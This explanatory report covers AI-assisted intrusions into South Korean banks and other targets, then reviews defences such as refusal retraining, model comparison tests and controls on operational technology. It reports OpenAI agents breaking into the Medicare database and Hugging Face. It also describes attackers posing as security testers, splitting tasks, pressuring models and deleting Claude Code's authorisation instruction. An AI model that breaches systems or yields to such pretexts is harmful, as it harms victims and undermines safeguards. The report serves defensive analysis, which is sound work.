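Outside attackers have used cheap Chinese models against banks, health care organisations and government ministries. In the best-documented case, an attacker combined two Chinese models with an American one to break into a series of South Korean financial companies in autumn 2026. Press accounts of the investigation describe ordinary commercial models, not versions altered to remove their refusals. Other attackers have got Claude to help them break into organisations, with its safeguards in place, by telling it they were security testers.

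### The South Korean breaches

*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches came to light on 30 September. The next day Shinhan Bank reported that the attacker had exposed the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank then reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. By 6 October the breaches were known to have affected seven companies and at least 68,000 people, most of them customers of Shinhan or of Yegaram Savings Bank, which reported 40,000. Police opened a formal investigation that day.

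On 14 October the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, raised the total to 16 companies and about 100,000 personal records. Park (2026) names all 16 in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The companies include four banks, four savings banks, two cryptocurrency businesses and the national federation of community credit co-operatives. Some records contained resident registration numbers, the country's national identity numbers.

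The regulator had found no evidence that account or card numbers leaked. This seems to conflict with earlier local reports, repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), that the 119 Kookmin customers' credit card information had leaked. The regulator's statement is later and probably better informed, but both could be true if the attacker saw card details other than the numbers.

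*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker entered one bank through a service that loan brokers use to check the progress of applications, and another through a system that supports employees working on mobile devices. The attacker did not need to enter the banks' core systems. Coker doesn't name the two banks, but Shinhan may be the first, because the incomes and loan limits it lost are the sort of data a loan service would hold.

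Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, thought this indirect route explained why the damage was fairly small, but warned that the attacks might have been a trial run for larger ones. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), which reports Hwang's comments, contrasts the case with a breach a year earlier at the retailer Coupang that affected 33 million users.

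Customers may have reacted more strongly than one would expect from the number of stolen records. Demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell by about 3 per cent at the five largest banks, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, a drop of about $15 billion (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). Fixed-term deposits fell by about 0.3 per cent after rising for five months.

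The timing suggests that the breaches caused the drop in deposits, but demand deposits also rise and fall with paydays and bills, and Park gives no figure for an ordinary early October. Two of the five banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, had detected attempted attacks but confirmed no leaks. Separate figures for each bank would show whether customers were mainly leaving the banks that had lost data.

### What investigators found

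Most public knowledge of the attacker's methods comes from *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, which the security company CrowdStrike published on 7 October 2026. CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server where the attacker had left a folder open to anyone on the internet. This led the company to a second server, in Hong Kong, with more open folders. Together, the servers held a working copy of ARTEX, its settings and the attacker's AI session histories.

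ARTEX, a Chinese program that was free at the time, automates penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its network to find weaknesses. The program connects to a separate language model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such programs can link the stages of an intrusion, so that an attacker needs less skill.

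The attacker's copy of ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and Grok 4.6, an American model, in some Claude Code sessions. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so a headline about an attack with "Claude" may refer only to the programming tool. Bot Mutiny notes that it isn't clear which model powered the attacker's other Claude Code sessions.

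Officials suspected that AI was involved before CrowdStrike published its findings. On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs of AI use in some of the attacks. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, thought AI use was highly likely because people would struggle to attack so many companies within days. CrowdStrike's files are much stronger evidence of AI use than the speed of the attacks, but some questions remain.

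| Question | What investigators had found by mid-October | What they had not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone steal data? | Incidents at 16 companies, exposing about 100,000 records | The final total |
| Did the attacker use AI? | ARTEX settings and AI session histories on the attacker's servers | Whether AI played a part at all 16 companies |
| Was there one attacker? | One internet address behind the attacks that CrowdStrike studied | Whether the same group carried out all the attacks |
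| Who was it? | Probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money | The person's identity |

CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" in the last of these findings (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026). In one session the user had asked for help with a CV, giving an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province, but they had earlier entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make them 19 (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026). CrowdStrike did not connect the attacks to any known hacking group (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). On 8 October, South Korean police were still considering both an individual and an organised group, and said that most of the internet addresses they had identified were used to hide the attacker's tracks.

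### Whether the models had lost their safeguards

The session histories could show whether any of the models refused a request. Coker, Lee and The Straits Times do not mention a refusal or an altered model in their accounts of CrowdStrike's findings, so the case provides no direct evidence that a lack of refusals made the attacks possible.

The attacker would have had little opportunity to alter two of the three models. Grok 4.6 is proprietary, so outsiders can't edit its weights. Bot Mutiny quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek V4.1-Flash through a reseller, in which case this model also ran on someone else's server. The reseller could have supplied an altered copy, but nobody has reported that.

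Anyone can download and change GLM-5.3. About a month before the attacks, the American start-up Abliteration released a version that had been altered not to refuse requests. But an attacker had little need for that version, because simple techniques usually got past the original model's safeguards in Anthropic's tests.

The attacker also made the task sound legitimate. One of the recovered files contained a prompt in Chinese with instructions for carrying out penetration tests. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 exploit tasks without mentioning a malicious purpose, the model never refused. GLM-5.3 could have complied with the attacker's prompt for the same reason, with its original safeguards intact.

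Lim told Lee that some Chinese models have relatively weak safeguards and that anyone in the world can modify them for malicious purposes. Lim made this general remark to warn against blaming China just because the attacker had used a Chinese tool.

Distillation is just as hard to blame. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distilling American models, but nobody has published a test of how distillation affected what V4.1-Flash or GLM-5.3 refuses to do.

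The case that provider-side safeguards failed is stronger. The reseller may have hidden the attacker from DeepSeek, much as resellers helped Chinese laboratories hide from Anthropic. In South Korea, CrowdStrike found the attacker only after the data had been taken, and did so through folders carelessly left open.

The models still seem to have mattered a great deal. When Moon (2026) asked what AI had enabled this fairly unskilled attacker to do, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers replied "All of it" (*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). Meyers also blamed poor security at the companies. The regulator's inspections support this. Of the 555 financial companies it reviewed, 130 had basic deficiencies, such as missing software updates or no round-the-clock monitoring.

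It is hard to say what would have happened if one of the models had refused. The attacker had three models to choose from. If each independently refused 90 per cent of harmful requests, at least one would comply with a given request about 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10 per cent for a single model. Real models tend to refuse similar requests, so switching would help the attacker less than this.

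### Attacks on other sectors

ARTEX's developer withdrew the program on 8 October because of its misuse, but existing copies remained in circulation. Nine days later a Chinese espionage group began using it against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

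The group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda mainly targeted foreign ministries and other government bodies. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), a German account of the findings, also lists telecoms providers in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines as targets. One part of the campaign targeted 19 American organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026).

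CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and was active inside them, fewer than 5 per cent of those targeted. The group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Its interest in nuclear companies is worrying, but trying to break into a company's network is far from having access to a reactor's controls. KIberblick reports that the group had spied on governments, think tanks and the energy sector for years before it adopted ARTEX, which probably only helped it break into more organisations in less time.

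Another group, which mainly targeted health care, compromised at least 15 organisations in Argentina between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike saw evidence that the group had stolen medical records from at least one of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. A second group, working in Chinese, compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. Both groups used Claude as well as DeepSeek.

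According to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, the security start-up Straiker found that a group called CyberCartel had used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

| Case | Chinese models | Also used | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 | Grok 4.6 | About 100,000 records exposed at 16 companies |
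| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek | Another commercial model | Confirmed break-ins at 9 of more than 200 targets |
| Argentine health care | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | At least 15 organisations compromised |
| Brazil and Colombia | DeepSeek Chat | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Government targets compromised |
| CyberCartel | A Moonshot model | Anthropic and SpaceX models | More than 400 targets, with no count of break-ins |

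The attackers used a mix of models. Meyers told WIRED that safeguards vary between models, even those from one company, and that the groups took advantage of the differences. They also almost always used older models. Meyers noted that legitimate users do this too, to save money. DeepSeek's low price may therefore explain its popularity with attackers just as well as any weakness in its refusals.

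The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 has also reported on hacking groups that use DeepSeek. The South Korean company Genians found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used or experimented with language models on its own machines, where no provider could monitor their use.

All of these attackers targeted data and office networks. No intruder in these cases used a low-cost model to reach the operational technology of a power station or waterworks.

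### Attacks with Claude's safeguards in place

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including banks and chemical manufacturers. The group told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The group broke into a few of its targets. Nobody had distilled, altered or repackaged the model, and Anthropic's safeguards were running throughout.

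Anthropic had disclosed a similar case three months earlier, in which one criminal used Claude Code against 17 organisations and stole bank details and medical records. Some ransom demands exceeded half a million dollars. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) argues that Anthropic stopped the attacker only after much of the harm had occurred.

The four groups that CrowdStrike studied in 2026 often claimed that their work was an authorised security test. The less skilled groups sometimes just tried to bully the model into accepting this claim. The Chinese-speaking group also tried to delete an instruction from Claude Code that restricts it to authorised security testing. This is the clearest attempt to remove a safeguard in any of these cases, and it targeted the software around an American model rather than the weights of a Chinese one.

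Claude's safeguards therefore did not stop determined attackers, which makes it harder to blame the attacks that used DeepSeek on its weaker safeguards. But Claude's safeguards may have stopped other people who don't appear in incident reports, either because they gave up after a few refusals or because Anthropic closed their accounts before they found a victim.

The incident reports are also biased toward attackers whose activity investigators could see. Anthropic can study misuse of Claude because the requests pass through its servers, and CrowdStrike learned about the South Korean attacker and all four of the other groups because they had left files exposed. An attacker who runs an altered model on a private machine and secures the folders would probably leave investigators no record of which model it was. The published cases would therefore look much the same whether such attacks were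 common or rare.

AI agents can cause a breach without a malicious user. Smalley reports that, according to Australian officials, OpenAI's agents hacked the country's Medicare database, which holds personal data on most Australians. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. For a health service, an American developer's failure to contain its own agents can be as serious as an attack by a criminal using a low-cost model.

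### When refusals hinder defenders

After the Hugging Face break-in, leading American models declined to analyse the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model the intruder's code and ask what it does, and an attacker whose code isn't working might send almost the same request. GLM-5.2 was probably useful to Hugging Face because it complies with such requests, a tendency that looked like a weakness when CAISI tested the model.

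Cisco's Talos researchers have argued that refusals burden defenders. Refusals hinder criminals less, because a criminal can lie about the purpose of a request, switch to another model or download one that doesn't refuse. A bank's security team may have to use whichever model the bank has approved, and may have little time to respond while an intruder is still in the network.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for help with security work, and 1 per cent come from attackers. If it refuses 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 10 per cent of everyone else's, it turns away 90 malicious requests and 990 legitimate ones, 11 times as many. That could still be worthwhile if a single successful attack does enormous damage, but much less so if most of the 90 attackers try another model.

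AI laboratories reply that attackers pose as defenders, as the state-sponsored group of 2025 and CrowdStrike's four groups did. If a model helped everyone who claimed to be investigating an incident, attackers would soon make the same claim, and their requests could be identical to those of an honest engineer.

Neither argument is enough to determine how firmly a model should refuse, because that also depends on what other models are available. In 2025, a refusal from Claude might have greatly hindered an attacker, because few other models could do the work. Now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which can complete some multi-stage attacks, a refusal from Claude hinders a competent attacker less, but it hinders a defender without access to another model as much as before.

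South Korean banks already buy software that does much the same job as ARTEX. Woori Bank uses a Korean tool called Xint, which generates attack scenarios and runs penetration tests on the bank's systems. A model that refused all exploit work would be of little use in such a tool. ARTEX's developer said the program was meant to help organisations test their security. A bank that had run it might have found the flaws in its loan and staff systems before the attacker did.

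Regulation, as well as model refusals, can keep defenders from using AI. South Korean rules require financial companies to separate their networks, which limits their use of outside AI services. After the attacks, the regulator's chairman said the government was considering easing those rules so that companies could use AI more actively for security. An open-weight model could avoid part of this limit, because a bank can run it inside the separated network.

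## Which protective measures work, and on what evidence

Developers can restore many of a model's refusals with about 1,000 training examples, as researchers have shown on DeepSeek's distilled models. This helps only people who want the refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them again. The measures that protect a utility most directly, such as denying a model access to equipment, don't depend on refusals. Government agencies recommend these measures based mainly on engineering experience.

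| Measure | Who applies it | Risk it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining to restore refusals | Developer or repackager | Misuse by a product's own users | Tested, mostly on small models |
| Training that resists removal | Developer | Attackers with their own copy | Tested, and stronger attacks broke some versions |
| Comparing a repackaged model with its original | Supplier or operator | Unsafe models inside the operator's systems | Finds losses in experiments |
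| Filters around the model | Supplier or operator | Misuse by users, and some hijacking | Tested as part of commercial products |
| Limits on access, human approval, manual fallback | Operator | Errors and hijacking | Recommended |
| Patching, divided networks, secure logins | Operator | Outside attackers, whatever model they use | Recommended after real incidents |
| Origin records | Supplier and buyer | Hidden faults in the operator's models | Recommended, with standards still developing |

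AI companies can also try to detect and block distillation, but this does nothing for the safety of models that are already in circulation.

### Strengthening refusals from within

The internal pattern that abliteration suppresses can also strengthen a model's refusals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used it to turn a model into its own safety teacher. The researchers ran the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and calculated the difference in its internal activity between the two sets. They added that difference to one layer of a copy of the model, at every position in the text. The altered copy refuses everything, including harmless requests, so it would be useless as a product, but it is a steady source of refusals.

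To find the important tokens, the researchers next had the copy refuse harmless requests and compared its token probabilities with the original model's. At each position, they gave a vote to each of the tokens whose probability had risen most, then kept the 50 tokens with the most votes.

Finally, the original model wrote its own replies to 100 harmful requests, and training pushed its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the copy's. At each position the loss is

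loss = sum over the 50 tokens of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the model's probability for a token and *q* is the copy's. Ordinary distillation would add up this quantity over the whole vocabulary, which would also disturb the words the model needs for mathematics or programming.

The table shows the average attack success rate on seven sets of harmful requests and the average score on five tests of general ability.

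| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability before | Ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

The method worked well on the Qwen models but had little effect on the larger Llama. The paper's figure of 1.48 per cent seems slightly too low, since the seven individual results average 1.60. A rival method reduced the smaller Llama's rate further, to 2.74 per cent, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 73 to 54 per cent.

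All four models already refused nearly everything, so the experiment shows that SafeSteer can reinforce working refusals, but not that it can repair a damaged model. It might work on models that lost their refusals by accident, because Guo and colleagues found the refusal signal still present after harmless fine-tuning, and Kadadekar found it almost unchanged in compressed models that had stopped refusing. An abliterated model is harder to repair, because someone has edited its weights to suppress the signal that SafeSteer needs to extract. A developer with access to the original model could perhaps extract the signal from that model instead.

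### Teaching distilled models to refuse

The evidence for distilled models is more direct. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) retrained three of DeepSeek's distilled models and one ordinary Qwen model. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, had R1 answer the resulting prompts, and used an automated classifier to keep only the safe answers. They trained the models on 1,000 of these answers and 100 answers to harmless questions.

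This did surprisingly little. Against PAIR, a program that repeatedly rewrites a harmful request in response to the model's replies, the average attack success rate fell from 76 to 63 per cent.

The researchers traced much of the problem to wavering in R1's reasoning. R1 would firmly reject a request to build a bomb, for example, but then consider whether it should still play the character that the jailbreak asked for. The classifier let these answers through because they contained nothing harmful, so their share of the data rose from 33 to 66 per cent after filtering. In a smaller trial, removing every other kind of flawed reasoning made no difference, but removing the wavering as well lowered one student model's attack success rate from 45 to 21 per cent.

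Throwing out every flawed answer would have left less than 7 per cent of the data, so the researchers instead told R1 to refuse harmful requests immediately, without looking for another way to comply, and collected new answers. After training on these, the average success rate of PAIR attacks fell to 13 per cent. The study's headline drop, from 63 to 13 per cent, therefore compares models trained on two different sets of answers. Compared with the untouched models, the rate fell from 76 to 13 per cent.

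The next table averages the results for plain requests, PAIR and a second attack that uses persuasion. The last column gives the share of 150 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that each model wrongly refused before and after training on the improved answers.

| Model | Untouched | R1's ordinary safe answers | Improved answers | Fixed refusal, no reasoning | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
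| DeepSeek's Qwen 7B student | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 63.3% | 0.8% → 6.7% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B student | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 34.7% | 2.6% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% → 10.7% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B student | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 26.7% | 2.0% → 7.3% |

Training a reasoning model on a single stock refusal did not make the smallest student model safer. It made Qwen3-14B safer, but cut its programming score from 64 to 26 per cent. Short reasoning before the refusal worked about as well as long reasoning, so developers don't need elaborate training examples.

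The improvement is large enough to be convincing even though the safety test had only 50 questions, so each question is worth two percentage points. The measure also lowered the Llama student's average score in mathematics and programming from 47 to 42, and made all four models refuse more harmless requests. For a utility's security staff, the extra refusals could matter more than the lower scores.

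Choosing the right teacher is harder. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* describes experiments with seven teachers and six students. Each teacher received a harmful request with a written safety policy, then generated its reasoning and an answer. The researchers removed the policy and trained the student on the reasoning and answer, so that it would learn to apply the policy without seeing it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its general ability after learning from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

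Student models that gave an unsafe answer often gave safe ones when asked again, and in many of these cases more than half of eight attempts were safe. A student's internal activity tended to be closer to that of the model it was built on when its answer was unsafe. The researchers therefore selected, from the eight attempts, the answer whose internal activity differed most from that of the original model. This reduced attack success rates by 28 to 35 per cent on three tests. A 30 per cent reduction would lower a rate of 20 per cent to 14 per cent.

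Choosing an answer at random had almost no effect, while choosing the one the student was most certain of raised the rates by 46 to 87 per cent. The researchers describe the method's "loss in utility" as "minimal", but scores fell by 8 per cent in mathematics and 11 per cent in general knowledge. The method also requires eight answers to every question and a copy of the older model. It could suit a company that hosts a model for the public, but an attacker running the same weights would leave it out.

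### Refusals that are hard to remove

Hostile retraining can undo every repair described so far, so some researchers have tried to make safety training that survives it. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated such attacks during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusted the starting weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fairly small changes to the attack, such as different training settings, could defeat this defence and a similar one. They also warned that tests of such defences can easily make them look more durable than they are.

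A different approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's original training data. The model withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier defences had, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

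Removing dangerous knowledge from a model is less promising as a defense against cyberattacks on infrastructure. A developer can remove much of a model's knowledge of virology and still sell a good programming assistant, but the knowledge needed to exploit software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

Complete protection is unlikely, because an attacker who has the model file can change any of its weights. A realistic aim would be to make altering the model more expensive. Vonk estimated the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. A defence that raised it to $1 million would stop most criminals, but not a government.

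### Testing a repackaged model before use

An operator usually can't retrain a supplier's model, but can test it. The most informative test is to send the original and repackaged models the same requests in the same prompt format, then score their responses with the same grader.

Suppose that a water company's software supplier offers a compressed and fine-tuned version of a public model. The company sends 320 harmful requests to each version. The original fulfils 39 of them, or 12 per cent, and the repackaged version fulfils 128, or 40 per cent. (These are close to the rates for the Llama student in Budathoki and colleagues' most damaging setting.) To judge whether this could be luck, the company calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such results would vary by chance. Across both models, 167 of 640 requests succeeded, a share of 0.26, so

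standard error = √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/320 + 1/320)) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The 28-point difference is about eight standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in 20, and a difference of eight almost never, so the repackaged version is worse on these requests.

To detect smaller losses, the company can compare the two models' responses to each request. Suppose the repackaged version fulfils 49 requests instead of 39. The difference is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence of a loss. But both models received the same requests, so the company can count those on which they disagreed. If the repackaged version newly fulfils 15 requests and newly refuses 5, the evidence is stronger, because 20 random changes would split at least that unevenly only about 4 per cent of the time.

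A perfect score on 300 harmful requests also does not rule out a true failure rate near 1 per cent. A model that fulfils 1 per cent of harmful requests has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 5 per cent, of fulfilling none of the 300. At that rate, a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful requests a year from the public could fail ten times.

The company should send about as many harmless requests as unsafe ones, including some that sound alarming, such as a question about shutting down a chlorine pump safely. Otherwise it can't distinguish a safer model from one that refuses everything. It should also look at the refusal rates for harmless and unsafe requests separately, because a combined score can hide a poor result on one of them. Dhoka and colleagues' combined score favoured a pruned model that refused only half of the unsafe requests.

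Refusal tests miss the failures that matter most to an honest operator, so other tests are worth adding. To test for agent hijacking, testers can hide instructions in the material an agent reads, as CAISI did. They should count how often the agent carries out those instructions, since it may describe an instruction as suspicious and still follow it.

For code security, the company can give both models the same ordinary programming tasks and have a scanner and an experienced programmer check the results. CrowdStrike's design of 50 tasks with five attempts each gives 250 programs per model. If about 19 per cent of the original model's programs have flaws, as with R1, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. The company could detect a rise of 7 points or more in that share, though somewhat less reliably than this calculation suggests, because five attempts at one task tend to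 fail together.

All these tests need repeating after every compression, fine-tuning or update, and after changes to settings such as cache compression. A company that tests 20 harmless updates and investigates every result that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time should expect about one false alarm.

Comparisons of this kind have worked in experiments. Kadadekar's before-and-after tests found losses of over 50 points that a check of text quality would have missed. But the water company may not know which original model to compare with, and a supplier may have trained its model on the same public test questions. A test of 300 requests will also miss a hidden backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

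The tests do nothing about outside attackers, who choose their own models.

### Controls outside the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks each request before it reaches the main model and each reply before it reaches the user. Compressing or fine-tuning the main model leaves the filter unchanged. If a damaged model fulfils 40 per cent of harmful requests and the filter misses 10 per cent of those replies, users receive harmful replies to 4 per cent of harmful requests.

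This calculation is optimistic, because a disguised request may get past both the model and its filter. Filters were among the safeguards that made Claude resist simple techniques in Anthropic's tests, but attackers who claimed to be security testers still got help from it. Filters can also miss a problem when the text looks harmless. The classifier that passed R1's wavering answers was looking for harmful content, and they contained none. For the same reason, a filter would probably pass an instruction to raise the pressure in a pipe to 7 bar.

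The most detailed official advice on models near physical equipment is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They observe that companies typically use language models in their office networks and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

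The agencies recommend keeping that separation when a model needs data from the plant. The plant should send copies of its sensor readings out to the machine running the model, without giving that machine a lasting connection back in. A hijacked model could then give staff false advice but couldn't send a command to a pump. The agencies also want companies to protect network diagrams and equipment lists, which stay useful to attackers for years. A model that drafts maintenance reports may need the readings but not the diagrams.

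The agencies recommend that a person approve any changes a model proposes to equipment. This is sensible but easy to overrate. If an agent proposes 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer will see a dangerous one about every 20 days, after roughly 1,000 sound ones, and few people stay attentive when problems are that rare. The agencies also warn that staff may come to rely on AI and lose the skills to work without it, and that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against independent evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

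Fatigue can affect staff who approve changes, but not a fixed limit in the equipment's own controller. Staff approval is more useful for changes within that limit, where the right decision depends on information the controller doesn't have, such as whether a test is really due that afternoon.

Operators also need a way to keep running without the model. The agencies recommend setting thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and including AI failures in emergency plans. Returning to the previous automation is usually easier than running the plant manually. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. A utility that removes its old automation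 after installing an AI agent would have only manual control to fall back on.

Many operators will receive AI inside equipment they buy. The agencies advise them to require suppliers to explain where the models run and to report any sign that a model gives improper advice. Operators should also ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection and whether they can switch off its AI features. These questions are useful even if the supplier can't trace the model's full ancestry.

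The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies report no trials that test how much any of these measures reduces accidents or attacks. The case for them is still good because a model with no route to a pump can't operate it, however it was trained, and an operator can check for such a route without understanding the model.

Putting the advice into practice is harder. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that operators can't easily replace many old control systems, and can't even isolate some of them without serious operational problems. Making security steps mandatory doesn't guarantee that agencies will take them. Starks (2026) reported in October, in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, that government auditors found US federal agencies had not taken required steps for their own operational technology.

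Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten newer practices from NIST, CISA and the NSA for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with AI agents. These practices are also voluntary.

### Defending against attackers who use AI

None of those controls on an operator's own models will stop an intruder who uses a different model. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a 30 November alert about ARTEX and similar programs, gives advice for that case. By then, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such programs in the United States, some at critical infrastructure organisations. The alert doesn't identify the models used in these attacks or report that any intruder reached physical equipment.

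CISA mainly observes that these programs exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more targets. It therefore recommends the familiar measures of disconnecting anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, installing security updates promptly, dividing the network, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. Its advice more specific to AI is to watch for sudden bursts of activity and to decide in advance who may shut down a system during an attack, because an agent working at machine speed may finish before a manager can be reached.

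CISA bases this on incidents rather than controlled trials, but the South Korean breaches support it. If an update would have fixed the flaw, keeping the loan service up to date could have stopped the intruder, whichever AI model they used.

Small utilities may struggle to do even this. Strand called the advice in a similar report excellent but said operators had needed it 15 or 20 years ago.

### Records of a model's origin

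Software companies can already supply a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, customers search their lists to see whether they are affected. A similar record for AI would have shown Cursor's customers that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model.

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), to be used alongside the ordinary software SBOM. They include the identity and origin of the data sets used throughout a model's life, its performance measures, the infrastructure it needs and its security measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The data set entry may be the most valuable for distilled models, because a complete one would list any answers collected from Claude, which comparing weights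 cannot reliably reveal.

But a company that obtained those answers through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to list them. The G7's guidance is also voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), though the firm thinks it could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

Technical proposals can solve part of the trust problem. *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends an existing format for software records to cover a model's lineage and training, and adds cryptographic checks. These checks can show that nobody has changed a record or swapped a file since the supplier signed for it, but the supplier could still have signed a false record, by mistake or on purpose. A buyer could test the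 claimed lineage with a tool like Cisco's, but only with access to the model's weights.

According to CyberScoop, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) supports these records but argues that they need foundational work before companies can adopt them widely.

An operator can use an accurate record of a model's origin to choose the right original for a comparison test and to check whether a newly discovered backdoor might affect its systems. Even an accurate record doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and it doesn't protect against an outside attacker.

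### The House committees' recommendations

The House committees made 12 recommendations in November 2026. IANS reports that they proposed an AI bill of materials to help buyers identify the models in a product and trace their origins. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Smalley adds a standard for where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

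These proposals differ considerably in how well the evidence supports them. Systematic evaluation has the best support, because tests have repeatedly found differences between models that their reputation or country of origin would not have predicted. For instance, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, while compression removed most of the refusals from a small American Llama model. It would make sense to evaluate American derivatives the same way.

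A ban on Chinese models in sensitive operations could reduce the risk of deliberate backdoors and dependence on a foreign supplier. It would be a poor substitute for testing refusals or limiting a model's access, since an American model can also make mistakes or follow a planted instruction. The ban would also depend on the bill of materials, because operators may not know which models their systems contain.

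The committees also want a competitively priced American open-weight alternative. This could give utilities a supplier they trust more, but it wouldn't make refusals harder to remove. People have often removed the refusals from Meta's Llama, which is American.
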